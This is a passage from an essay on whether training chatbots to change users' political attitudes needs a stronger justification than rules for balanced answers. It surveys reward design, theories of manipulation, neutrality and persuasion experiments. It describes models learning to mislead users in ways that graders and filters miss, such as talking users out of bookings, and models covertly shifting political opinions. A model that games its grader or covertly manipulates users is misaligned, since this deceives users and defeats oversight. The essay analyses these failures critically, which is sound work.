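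Stray thinks that how we judge a shift in attitudes depends on why people changed their minds. A shift towards Biden might come from good arguments or from the omission of arguments, and we can't tell which from the size of the shift. Feeling thermometer ratings, which measure how warmly people feel, have the same limitation. Rewarding a model for increasing warmth therefore rewards good and bad reasons equally, and rewarding it for causing no change penalizes both equally.

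### Penalties for unwanted shifts

A more refined idea is to penalize only the changes that a system itself causes and shouldn't. Carroll and colleagues describe research on recommender systems that estimates how a user's preferences would have shifted without the recommender and treats departures from that path as suspect. Added to an attitude reward, the penalty might look like this:

> reward = attitude gain − λ × (shift caused by the system)

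The number λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. If the penalty covers the same attitude as the gain, it achieves nothing useful. A gain of 6 degrees becomes 6 − 6λ, so the ranking of replies stays the same when λ is below 1, and the highest-scoring reply is one that leaves the attitude unchanged when λ is above 1.

The penalty therefore has to cover other attitudes, such as warmth towards the user's own party. With λ set to 1, the souring reply in the earlier example falls from 9 to 0, because all of its reward came from making the Democrat like her own side less. This helps, but the flattering reply still scores 6, which is now the highest score. Adding her opinions on gun policy to the penalty could make the problem worse, because the evidence in the balanced reply is the most likely to change them.

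The method assumes that the developer can list and measure every attitude worth protecting and can estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. That baseline is unclear, because the user might instead have asked a different chatbot, read a newspaper or watched an angry video. If she would have become more hostile on her own, the penalty discourages the model from preventing that.

### Cutting the path through the user

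Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to manipulate. In their simplest example, a person is standing on a short path beside a river. The system can take a longer path for a small reward or push the person into the river and use the short path, and ordinary training favors pushing.

The designers mark the person's position as a delicate state, meaning a part of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means to an end. They then optimize the system as if the person would stay on the short path whatever it did. Pushing the person no longer appears to clear the way, so the system takes the long path. It can still respond to the world as it finds it, so it will use the short path if that path is already clear.

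This idea is promising for an ordinary chatbot. A developer could train it to be helpful and mark users' political attitudes as delicate, so that the chatbot would gain nothing by changing those attitudes to make users easier to please. The training requires a causal model good enough to calculate what reward each reply would have earned if it had not affected those attitudes. Carroll and colleagues warn that the lines between a person's beliefs, preferences and moods are hard to draw, and a causal model that draws them in the wrong place could leave the chatbot with an incentive to manipulate. Even without that incentive, the chatbot might still change people's attitudes by accident, and nothing in the training would discourage it.

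The method runs into a contradiction with an attitude target, because the developer wants to change the same attitude that needs protecting. Cutting the path through the user's feelings would remove the reward altogether. The developer could instead remove only the reward for politeness, by cutting the path through the user's guess about what the survey is for. But this requires knowing how the user would have rated Republicans if she hadn't guessed, and the survey gives only a single rating that mixes her feelings with her politeness.

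### Adding honesty rules

The most practical remedy is probably to combine an attitude reward with an output norm. A grader checks each reply for honesty. A reply that fails earns nothing, and the rest earn more the more warmth they produce. The 2025 study found that falsehoods added nothing to persuasion, which suggests that the developer would lose little by banning false claims and that training would put little pressure on the model to break the ban.

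However, the grader has to do more than check facts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane and tells him about recent crashes, all of which really happened. The flattering reply works the same way and would pass any fact-check. The grader would also have to notice what a reply leaves out, which means knowing what a fair reply would include. If it can do that reliably, the flattering and souring replies both fail and the balanced one scores highest.

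Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as much as three-quarters of the data, improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but didn't make it much safer.

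A grader that catches nearly all misleading replies can still fail, because training reinforces the ones it misses. Suppose a model tries 1,000 replies. 500 are fair and score about 2 points each, and 500 are misleading and would score about 6. If the grader catches 98% of the misleading replies, 10 get through. Those 10 have the highest rewards among the replies that passed, so training makes the model write more like them, and the next batch will contain more replies of the kind the grader misses.

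## Why might changing attitudes need a stronger justification?

Better training methods might stop a depolarizing chatbot from misleading people. Some critics would still object to a company trying to change how users feel about the other party, even if they accepted its rule about balanced answers. Five arguments support treating the two differently, some much stronger than others.

### A goal leaves the means open

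1. An output norm forbids certain ways of treating users, however much good those ways might do.
2. An attitude target forbids none, because any reply that moves the rating counts as a success.
3. Users have a claim that a chatbot not treat them in certain ways, for example by deceiving them, even for a good cause.
4. Therefore, a developer who adopts an attitude target has to justify the means as well as the goal.

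The argument borrows an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose W is about to kill three people, and A can stop him only by killing B, who has done nothing wrong. If A's goal were to minimize murders, A should kill B. The side constraint forbids this, even though three people will die instead of one.

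A company can treat honesty as a goal or as a side constraint. If its goal is to minimize deception, it might let its chatbot mislead one user to keep a rival's chatbot from misleading three, which a side constraint would rule out.

The difference also affects how a developer writes a reward. In the earlier example about gun violence, the balanced reply earned 2 points and the flattering reply, which left out some Republicans' votes, earned 6. If the developer subtracts 3 points for a misleading omission, the flattering reply still scores higher, with 3 points to 2. If the omission cancels the whole reward, the flattering reply scores 0 and the balanced reply keeps its 2 points. Only the second design resembles a side constraint, because no amount of warmth can make up for the omission.

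Nozick's reason for side constraints was that people live separate lives. One person may accept a painful operation for her own later health, but a society isn't a larger person who can trade one member's loss for another's gain. If a chatbot misleads a Democrat to make the country calmer, any benefit to other people doesn't compensate her for being misled.

A company could answer that she benefits too, since hostility is unpleasant. Nozick himself saw that an argument against sacrificing one person for another doesn't show that it is wrong to interfere with someone for her own good. His typical examples are also much worse than a one-sided answer about Congress, and the encyclopedia concludes that he offers suggestive material for side constraints but not a compelling case. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) identifies an unjustified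 step in his discussion from "to some extent" to "entirely." People may have some protection against others using them for good causes without having absolute protection.

Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reject the third premise. According to course notes from Pomona College, utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, usually respond to Nozick by first denying that violating someone's rights would produce the best result. They then add that if it did, in some extreme situation, it would be the right thing to do. On this view, a misleading answer that prevented a civil war would be justified, and it would be strange to call deception bad but refuse to reduce the total amount of it.

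But a consequentialist has to judge an attitude target by its results. The warming measured so far has been small, and researchers have rarely found that it improves democratic attitudes. She has to weigh any benefit against the harm of a chatbot that people can no longer trust about politics. So she too has reason to demand strong evidence, though for her the issue is whether the target works.

The argument succeeds against an attitude target that comes with no rules about how to reach it, but a developer can answer much of it by adding such rules. If they excluded every unacceptable way of making someone feel warmer, the argument would give no reason to object to the goal.

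### Influence that bypasses reasoning

1. It wrongs people to influence them by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, even if the result is good.
2. An attitude target can reward a model for doing so.
3. Therefore, good results aren't enough to justify an attitude target.

Whether this is right depends on what counts as manipulation. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

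It is more useful to think of bypassing reason as hidden influence than as leaving a person's deliberation out completely, because hardly anything a chatbot writes does the latter, the way people imagine subliminal advertising does. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what affected her decision.

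The philosopher Robert Noggle defended a trickery account of manipulation in 1996. He held that beliefs, feelings and attention each have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, a feeling if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on something that matters less for the choice at hand. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's work the most significant attempt to clarify the subject.

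On a pressure account, manipulation makes refusing worse for the person being manipulated but stops short of coercion. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with her.

Two more recent accounts try to cover both trickery and pressure. Noggle (2025) proposes that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgment. Michael Klenk (2022) focuses on the manipulator's attitude and argues that manipulators are negligent, because they use a method without caring whether it reveals to the other person any reason to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants.

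The table applies these accounts to three ways of making the Democrat warmer towards Republicans. The chatbot might give her accurate facts about what Republicans believe, give her the flattering reply, or nag her until she says something kind about them.

| Manipulation is ... | Accurate facts | Flattering reply | Nagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | No |
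| Pressure | No | No | Yes |
| Inducing a mistake | No | Yes | Yes, if she gives in against her better judgment |
| Negligent influence | Yes, if the system chose them only for their effect | Yes | Yes |

Most of the accounts condemn particular methods, so they would allow a developer to pursue warmth by giving people accurate information. They don't rule out appeals to emotion either. The encyclopedia notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking aren't obviously manipulative, and that moral appeals often ask us to imagine how someone else feels. Likewise, the portrait of the likeable Republican hunter isn't manipulative just because it is touching.

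Klenk's account of manipulation poses the most serious problem for attitude targets. A reward based only on thermometer ratings doesn't depend on whether a reply gives the user a good reason to feel warmer. Even an accurate reply could then be manipulative, because the system would have written something false if that had raised the ratings more. No one could detect this by reading the reply, since it depends on how the developer chose what to reward.

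Klenk's account also helps with the problem of intention. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional, and it is doubtful whether a language model intends anything. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different designs and keeps those that make people more likely to vote for a candidate. It might keep designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates people only in a looser sense. Another option is to hold the designer responsible for carelessness, which seems right for a company that rewards warmth without checking how the model produces it.

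The first premise is harder to defend than it looks, because manipulation sometimes seems justified. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. If her friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision, he probably does the right thing, although helping her without manipulation would have been better. Susser and colleagues also accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation.

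Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use harmless non-rational influence to put each other at ease. A chatbot that calmed a nervous user before discussing abortion might be doing the same. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disputes the usual explanation that manipulation is wrong because it reduces autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims online manipulation reduces autonomy has to test this empirically.

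These replies show that the first premise is too strong if it means that manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. But they are compatible with a weaker version, on which manipulating someone needs an excuse and persuading them with good reasons doesn't. This weaker premise is enough to put the burden of justification on a developer who uses a reward that doesn't distinguish between the two, but not to condemn a developer who aims at warmth only through accurate and relevant information.

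### Is less hostility what people should want?

1. A company that sets out to change people's attitudes should be able to justify the change to them.
2. Reasonable people disagree about whether they ought to feel less hostile to their political opponents.
3. Therefore, the company needs a better justification than its own belief that less hostility is good.

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, give the second premise its strongest support. They argue that researchers can see polarization as a central threat to democracy only by ignoring inequality. When a group with little power demands equal treatment, it threatens the status of more powerful groups, which often respond with a backlash. Kreiss and McGregor cite the politics of Reconstruction after the American Civil War, the civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter. In their view, all three helped move the United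 States towards a multiracial democracy, and such efforts often increase polarization.

Kreiss and McGregor write that "we cannot sacrifice equality and justice on the altar of social cohesion." A measure of polarization records how far apart two groups are, but not whether one of them is asking for equal rights and the other is refusing. A chatbot rewarded for closing the gap would treat anger at an injustice the same way as anger at people who protest against it.

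A Democrat may be furious with Republicans because she thinks they tolerate racist policing, and a Republican may be furious with Democrats because he thinks abortion kills children. Each would say their anger is apt, meaning that it fits a real wrong. By Noggle's 1996 standard, a feeling falls short of its ideal when it doesn't suit the situation, so calming someone whose anger is apt would make the feeling worse in one important respect, even if calm is more pleasant. But the company can't tell whose anger is apt without taking a position on policing and abortion, and a project to reduce hostility was supposed to avoid that kind of judgment.

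The political theorist Chantal Mouffe offers another reason to doubt that warmth is the right target. As Stray summarizes her view, political factions have incompatible values and goals, and democracy works only if they see each other as adversaries to compete with rather than enemies to destroy. Adversaries don't have to like each other. Two Democrats might both rate Republicans at 20 degrees on a feeling thermometer, even though one insists that Republicans take office when they win and the other wants to stop them by any means.

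Other researchers, by contrast, see mutual hostility as a harm that both parties share. Kreiss and McGregor treat *Political Sectarianism in America*, a 2020 article in *Science* by Finkel and colleagues, as an influential statement of this view. In their account of it, Americans have sorted themselves into parties along lines such as race, which has led them to dislike and distrust the other side and to believe their own is morally superior. The article discusses changes to social media that might help, including to ranking algorithms.

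There are good reasons to hold this view. Large majorities in both parties worry about growing division, according to the survey that Jia and colleagues cite, so the goal of reducing it isn't just an elite preference. Kreiss and McGregor also accept that polarization is dangerous when it destroys people's tolerance of opposing groups or their trust that the other side will hold free and fair elections. And the fact that movements for equality provoke hostility doesn't mean the hostility helps them. A civil rights campaigner could reasonably want the same reforms with less hatred.

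The disagreement is therefore mostly about which hostility to reduce. Anger at Republicans for a view that few of them hold isn't apt by anyone's standard, and correcting that mistake would be easy to defend to almost everybody. A general target of more warmth is much harder to defend, because it also means reducing hostility that people have thought about and want to keep. To avoid this objection, a developer would need a narrower target, which a thermometer rating couldn't measure.

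### Millions of small pushes

1. A single chatbot can talk with millions of people, so even a slight push on each of them can change a society.
2. An attitude target points all those pushes in the same direction.
3. The more someone can change a society, the stronger the justification they need.
4. Therefore, an attitude target for a widely used chatbot needs a stronger justification than one person's attempt to change attitudes, or than a rule whose effects on attitudes point in different directions.

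Stray describes a shift towards Biden among people who talked with language models. The shift was so small that no individual would notice it, but at its largest it exceeded Trump's margin in the 2024 popular vote.

The direction of the pushes matters as much as their number. Imagine 10,000 teachers who each shift their students' views by 2 points, some to the left and some to the right, as if by coin toss. Most of the shifts cancel out. The average shift across all the students will typically be about

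> 2 ÷ √10,000 = 0.02 points

If one chatbot taught all the students and shifted them by 2 points in the same direction, the average shift would be 2 points, a hundred times as much. A single chatbot's mistakes would also be harder to correct. If one teacher is wrong about which attitudes are healthy, her students will meet others who disagree with her, but nobody corrects a chatbot's mistakes this way if most people use the same one.

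Mass media can reach millions of people, but they show everyone the same message. Susser and colleagues argue that digital systems are better suited to manipulation because they collect information about each person's weaknesses and adapt to it in real time. They mention internal Facebook documents, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, that described an alleged ability to tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A chatbot that remembers its users could reach as many people as television while talking to each of them privately, and they wouldn't know if it told other people something different.

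Scale also multiplies benefits. If slightly warmer feelings are good for people, giving them to 50 million users is better than giving them to 50. Governments don't need to apologize for how many people an accurate vaccine campaign reaches. Output norms also operate at scale. When OpenAI dropped its rule against trying to change anyone's mind, the change applied by default to everyone who used its models. If the company's idea of balance is slightly off, millions of people get the same slightly unbalanced answers.

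The number of users raises the stakes of both approaches, so it doesn't by itself favor either one. The objection to attitude targets is that they deliberately push users in the same direction, and training will strengthen that push if it can. The argument is more convincing for votes than for warmth. Elections have a threshold, so a shift of one point can change who governs. Raising the average rating of Republicans from 25 degrees to 27 has no similar effect unless the extra warmth changes how people vote, which the developer would then have to study.

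### What a user can check

1. People can guard against an influence only if they have some way to detect it.
2. A user can read an answer and check whether it is balanced.
3. She can't check what the conversation did to her feelings, because she can't know how she would have felt without it.
4. Therefore, an attitude target deprives her of a protection that an output norm gives her, and the developer has to make up for it.

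Many things influence us, and most of them don't feel like manipulation. Susser and colleagues think this is because we can usually notice an influence and take it into account. If a friend tells the Democrat to give Republicans a chance, she can consider what the friend wants and decide how much weight to give the advice. She can't do this with a change in her feelings that she hasn't noticed, or that she attributes to a good day.

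Asking her about it afterwards doesn't help much. Carroll and colleagues warn that people can be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them may encourage them to say yes. Their paper also discusses a definition of harm under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. To apply that definition, she would need to know how her life would have gone otherwise.

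The weak point of this argument is the second premise, which overestimates what readers can notice. A user who doesn't know about the votes left out of the flattering reply can't tell that they are missing. She also normally sees only one answer, so she would miss the covert bias that Phan and colleagues found by comparing pairs of answers, or a slant that comes from ChatGPT's memory of her earlier conversations.

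The third premise is true of individual users but not of researchers. Without the company's help, Piccardi and colleagues measured how X's feed affected people's feelings. If outsiders can detect an attitude effect, they can warn users about it.

Unequal treatment in a chatbot's output is still much easier to show than a change in users' attitudes. A journalist needs two accounts and an afternoon to show that a chatbot treats two parties unequally. The Piccardi experiments each needed hundreds of people and still gave only a rough estimate of the effect. A user who suspects bias can also send her transcript to someone who knows more about Congress, but she has nothing in particular to send if she suspects that a chatbot has made her feel too warmly towards Republicans.

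Anthropic thinks clear rules have an advantage in not requiring trust in the good sense of whoever follows them. It thinks they make most sense when mistakes would be so serious that people need to be able to predict and evaluate the behavior. An attitude target requires more trust from users, because they have to rely on the developer to choose a good goal and to report honestly on whether the model is reaching it by acceptable means.

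### Teachers and therapists

Several respected professions involve changing attitudes. A therapist helps a client feel less angry, and a teacher tries to make students curious or tolerant. If they don't need a special justification, it seems unfair to demand one for a chatbot. Stray makes the related point that an educational system has to teach and that a news bot that could never change anyone's views would be dysfunctional.

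One possible reason comes from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation is immoral when it violates the terms of the relationship between two people. Those terms vary with the relationship. A client who sees a therapist about his temper has asked for help with it. If he had come about insomnia and the therapist used the sessions to make him like Republicans more, he would have good reason to complain, even if he slept better and liked his neighbors more.

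A therapist is also supposed to work for the client, whereas depolarization is partly for the benefit of other people, such as the user's neighbors or the country as a whole. These interests often coincide, but not always. If a woman goes to town meetings because she is angry at a politician, calming her might make the country more peaceful but harm her own cause. A good therapist would ask what she wanted, while a chatbot with an attitude target would be working toward a goal set in advance.

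Teachers are a closer comparison because society asks them to shape students who haven't chosen the goal. Whether a company or a government may give a chatbot a similar civic role is a separate question. But teachers face limits that a chatbot's developer may not. Parents and school boards can find out what they teach, and students hear other opinions from other teachers. We also expect teachers to work mainly by giving reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers for her. The class makes the student more autonomous in the long run, but many people would still think the teacher should have talked to her honestly.

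None of these differences depends on the teacher or therapist being human. Suppose a Democrat asks a chatbot to help her stop hating her Republican brother-in-law before Thanksgiving. She set the goal, she knows what the chatbot is trying to do, and she can stop whenever she likes. Refusing would show little respect for her autonomy, and it would conflict with Anthropic's aim that Claude treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Teaching and therapy therefore show that trying to change attitudes can be legitimate, but they don't justify a company in giving every conversation that aim, including conversations with people who only wanted to know what was in a gun-control bill.

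### A higher burden of proof

Philosophers distinguish several ways in which something can be wrong, which helps clarify what a "stronger" justification is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that manipulation is presumed wrong, but circumstances can remove or outweigh that presumption. Misdirection in a card game isn't wrong at all, because the players expect it. Tricking a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb may still be wrong, but saving many lives outweighs that wrong. An interrogator who could get the same information honestly should do so.

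A similar presumption applies to attitude targets. The woman with the brother-in-law removes it by asking for help. Without such a request, a company would have to outweigh the presumption, partly by showing that a rule couldn't provide much the same benefit. If a norm of answering accurately when people ask about the other party already makes them warmer toward that party, as work by Lira Luttges and colleagues suggests it might, the company has to justify an attitude reward by its additional benefit.

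The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it is here. Suppose a company estimates that a change to its chatbot will make users 2 degrees warmer, but the true effect could be close to zero, and nobody has tested whether the change makes the model less accurate. For an ordinary product change, a promising estimate might be enough to go ahead. Under a higher burden, the company would have to run the missing tests first, and it would leave users' attitudes alone if the results were still unclear. Good enough evidence could still meet this burden, so it isn't a prohibition. It also doesn't assume that a chatbot can avoid influencing people, which is doubtful whatever rules the chatbot follows.

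Some output norms should need the same stronger justification. For example, a rule might require every answer about politics to mention a likeable supporter of the party the user dislikes. The rule's purpose is to change how users feel, it pushes everyone in the same direction, and the likeable supporter usually has no bearing on the question. Anyone can check the rule by reading the answers, and it leaves the model little freedom to find worse methods, but writing the goal as a rule about text doesn't make it easier to justify to a user who thinks her anger is apt.

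Even-handedness is less suspect, because a developer can defend it as a fair way to treat people who disagree, whatever effect it has on their feelings. But it can still be disputed. Kreiss and McGregor criticize platforms for avoiding conflicts over racial equality by promoting civil discourse, and they might say the same of a chatbot that treats a movement for equal rights and its opponents equally. A developer who chooses equal treatment on such questions needs to justify it with more than the claim that it is only setting a rule for answers.

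## Do rules for answers avoid shaping attitudes?

Experiments mostly support the claim that rules for answers shape attitudes too. A skeptic could argue that this makes the distinction between attitude targets and output norms empty, since any answer about politics leaves its reader with some impression, and a developer who picks a rule also picks the resulting impressions, whether or not anyone measures them. But it doesn't follow that the developer might as well aim at attitudes directly.

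### Shifts that nobody asked for

The shift towards Biden mentioned earlier comes from an experiment in *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024). In it, 695 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with GPT-4, Claude 3 or Llama 3 for five exchanges. Before and after, each voter divided 100 points between the candidates to show how strongly they leaned towards each. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Another 240 voters wrote down their political thoughts without talking to a model. Relative to this control group, the three models raised Biden's share by 1.5 to 2.3 points. When each person is counted as one vote, his lead among those who talked to a model grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

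The models were not told to persuade anyone, but they were told to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies in every reply and to keep this instruction secret. A chatbot that followed Anthropic's current rules wouldn't volunteer such thoughts. Models of the time also treated the candidates unequally. In a separate test, 18 models refused to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, but refused only 16.9% of the time for Trump's. Paired prompts would reveal that gap, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens without an output norm than with one.

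GPT-4 leaned least towards Biden in conversation and Llama 3 leaned most, yet GPT-4 moved Trump supporters by 3.3 points and Llama 3 by only 0.8, which should still worry supporters of output norms. Some Trump supporters complained about an obvious slant, while one participant praised a model for making valid points and not being biased. The groups were small and the pattern may be due to chance, but people may well be more open to a source that seems fair than to an openly partisan one.

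A model can also seem moderate on average while taking strongly partisan positions on individual topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' apparent moderation came from such positions offsetting one another. Voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points on average towards that model's position. A chatbot could therefore pass a test of overall slant while pushing people left on one issue and right on another.

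Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to everyday use in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Their 1,912 participants read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led American universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's account, and others read one by GPT-4o. The researchers had either told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher (the default version) or given it a set of liberal or conservative opinions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

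| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

An accurate summary written without any instruction to slant it thus moved opinions about half as far as a deliberately liberal one. The effect is small, and it wasn't statistically significant among liberal, moderate or conservative readers taken separately. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether GPT-4o pushed readers to the left or Wikipedia pushed them to the right. Wikipedia has its own output norm, the neutral point of view policy. Stray says that under this policy, all the major participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately. The two accounts left readers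 with different opinions, so at least one of them must have had an effect.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, showed the chatbot their plan and then revised it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans with the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. The chatbots used similar persuasion techniques but framed the choice differently. The conservative one emphasized security, for example. About 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognized the bias, but the researchers found no sign that recognizing it protected them from its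 influence.

In the other task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure topics. On topics that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to leave), the odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats with the conservative chatbot as for Democrats with the neutral one. (The regression coefficient was 0.98, and e^0.98 is about 2.7.)

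The neutral chatbot's results matter most for the skeptic's objection. It declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a political quiz. Yet on topics that liberals usually support, such as a wildlife-protection law from 1900, both Democrats and Republicans became more liberal after talking with it, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further. Four out of five participants had opened by asking what the topic was, and an accurate description of a law against trading in illegally caught animals may be enough to make it sound sensible. The study had no group without a chatbot, so people might have shifted anyway when they answered a second time, but neutral information plausibly changed their minds.

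### Neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. (Jillian Fisher also led the experiment with the neutral chatbot.) In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls described neutrality of aim, under which the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another. A comprehensive doctrine is someone's overall view of life and of right and wrong, such as a religion. Neutrality of effect is much more demanding, because it would forbid the state to make people more likely to accept one doctrine than another unless it also compensated for the effect.

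Rawls defended a form of neutrality of aim and gave up on neutrality of effect as impracticable. If a country protects freedom of religion, some faiths will grow and others will shrink, and he thought it futile to try to counteract this. Critics object that a community that keeps losing its children to the surrounding culture gains little from learning that nobody intended it. Joseph Raz, who rejected neutrality as a political ideal, discussed it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) in terms of how much someone helps or hinders each side, which makes effects hard to ignore.

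Suppose the briefing from the gun-control example, which gives the best arguments and evidence on each side, moves readers an average of 3 points towards supporting a rifle ban. If the developer wrote the rule behind it only to treat both sides fairly, the briefing is neutral in aim but not in effect. To make it neutral in effect, the developer would have to weaken the case for a ban or pad the case against it, which is the problem with the zero-change target.

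Neutrality of effect also has to be measured from a starting point, and readers' earlier opinions are an odd choice because they depend partly on what people happened to hear before. If most readers had heard mainly from opponents of a ban, even a fair account would tend to move them towards supporting it. A developer who insisted on no net change in opinion would preserve whatever slant people already had.

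Good intentions aren't enough either. In a simulated election that Potter and colleagues ran 100 times per model, 16 of the 18 models chose Biden every time, which could have happened without anyone planning it. An output norm requires equal treatment in the text, so a developer can break it despite having the best intentions, or meet it even though readers change their minds.

### Foreseeing an effect without intending it

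Moral philosophers have long distinguished what people intend from what they foresee. A dentist who drills a tooth foresees pain, but the treatment would still succeed if the patient felt none, whereas a torturer whose victim felt no pain would have failed. Similarly, if the briefing changes nobody's opinion, a developer who wanted more support for a ban has failed, but one who wanted fair answers has still achieved that goal.

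Whether a developer intends a shift in attitudes or only foresees it affects what happens next. Some consequentialists would say the distinction makes no difference to the reader, who has moved 3 points either way. But a developer who intends the shift will try to make it larger, while one who only foresees it has no reason to. If the developer uses an attitude reward, training will enlarge the shift automatically.

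People are responsible for effects they foresee, even when they don't intend them. We would blame a dentist for the pain if he had an anesthetic and didn't bother to use it. A developer who knows that a rule shifts the attitudes of millions of people in one direction should at least look for an equally fair rule that shifts them less.

### Someone has to choose the order

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that choice architecture, the arrangement of options, is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food first, and customers take more of what they see first. A chatbot likewise has to put some argument first and use some word for each disputed thing. Stray points out that Google Maps shows different borders in different countries. He also describes Emillie de Keulenaar's finding that language models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh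 belongs to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

A developer can't avoid having some influence, but it can choose how to use it, just as a cafeteria manager can choose whether to arrange the food for customers' health, for profit or at random. Suppose the briefing moves readers 5 points towards a ban when the arguments for a ban come first, and 1 point when the arguments against come first. The developer can still choose which order to use.

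> effect of the content = (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 points
>
> effect of the order = (5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 2 points in either direction

The order of the arguments gives nobody a reason to favor or oppose a ban. The developer can shuffle the order for each reader so that its effects cancel out on average, without removing any arguments. The other 3 points come from what the briefing tells people, and may be what a good answer should produce. If the developer always put the arguments for a ban first because that order moved people further, it would be setting a small attitude target, even though both versions were balanced.

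Another response is to let users choose. Andrew Hall, in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, objects to chatbots that guess a user's politics and quietly adapt to them. He built a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. He also sketches versions that show two perspectives side by side or have users pick a viewpoint in advance. These designs make the slant visible, but someone still has to write the first answer and decide which ideologies to offer. Many users may also never open the menu.

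### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues give several reasons why full neutrality is impossible. The ideal of neutrality already favors values such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the middle is also a position. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger. No one can confirm that a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intentions. Models also learn from biased data, and their answers vary so much that even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer.

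The first of these points is the most damaging to a rule for answers, because a user who thinks politeness towards her opponents is a surrender won't accept a courteous two-sided answer as neutral. The argument about silence is mainly about effects. The lack of a neutral midpoint is a serious problem for the training method that rewarded answers for falling halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning one. It matters much less for a rule that a model should write equally good essays for both sides, which doesn't need one.

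Fisher, Appel and colleagues adopt Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | The choice of facts can suggest a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
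| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels it | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Some users need a more personal answer |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leaning | It may strengthen what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed |
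| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Most current models lean the same way |

None of the eight approaches depends on measuring how users' attitudes change, so a developer could write most of them as output norms. But some of them conflict. A model can't treat everyone alike and also mirror each user's politics, and mirroring hardly seems neutral. The two forms of transparency look weak given the budget experiment, where noticing the bias didn't seem to help. Reasonable pluralism is the most promising approach for contested questions, though it can go badly wrong when the views presented aren't equally well supported.

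### When the evidence favors one side

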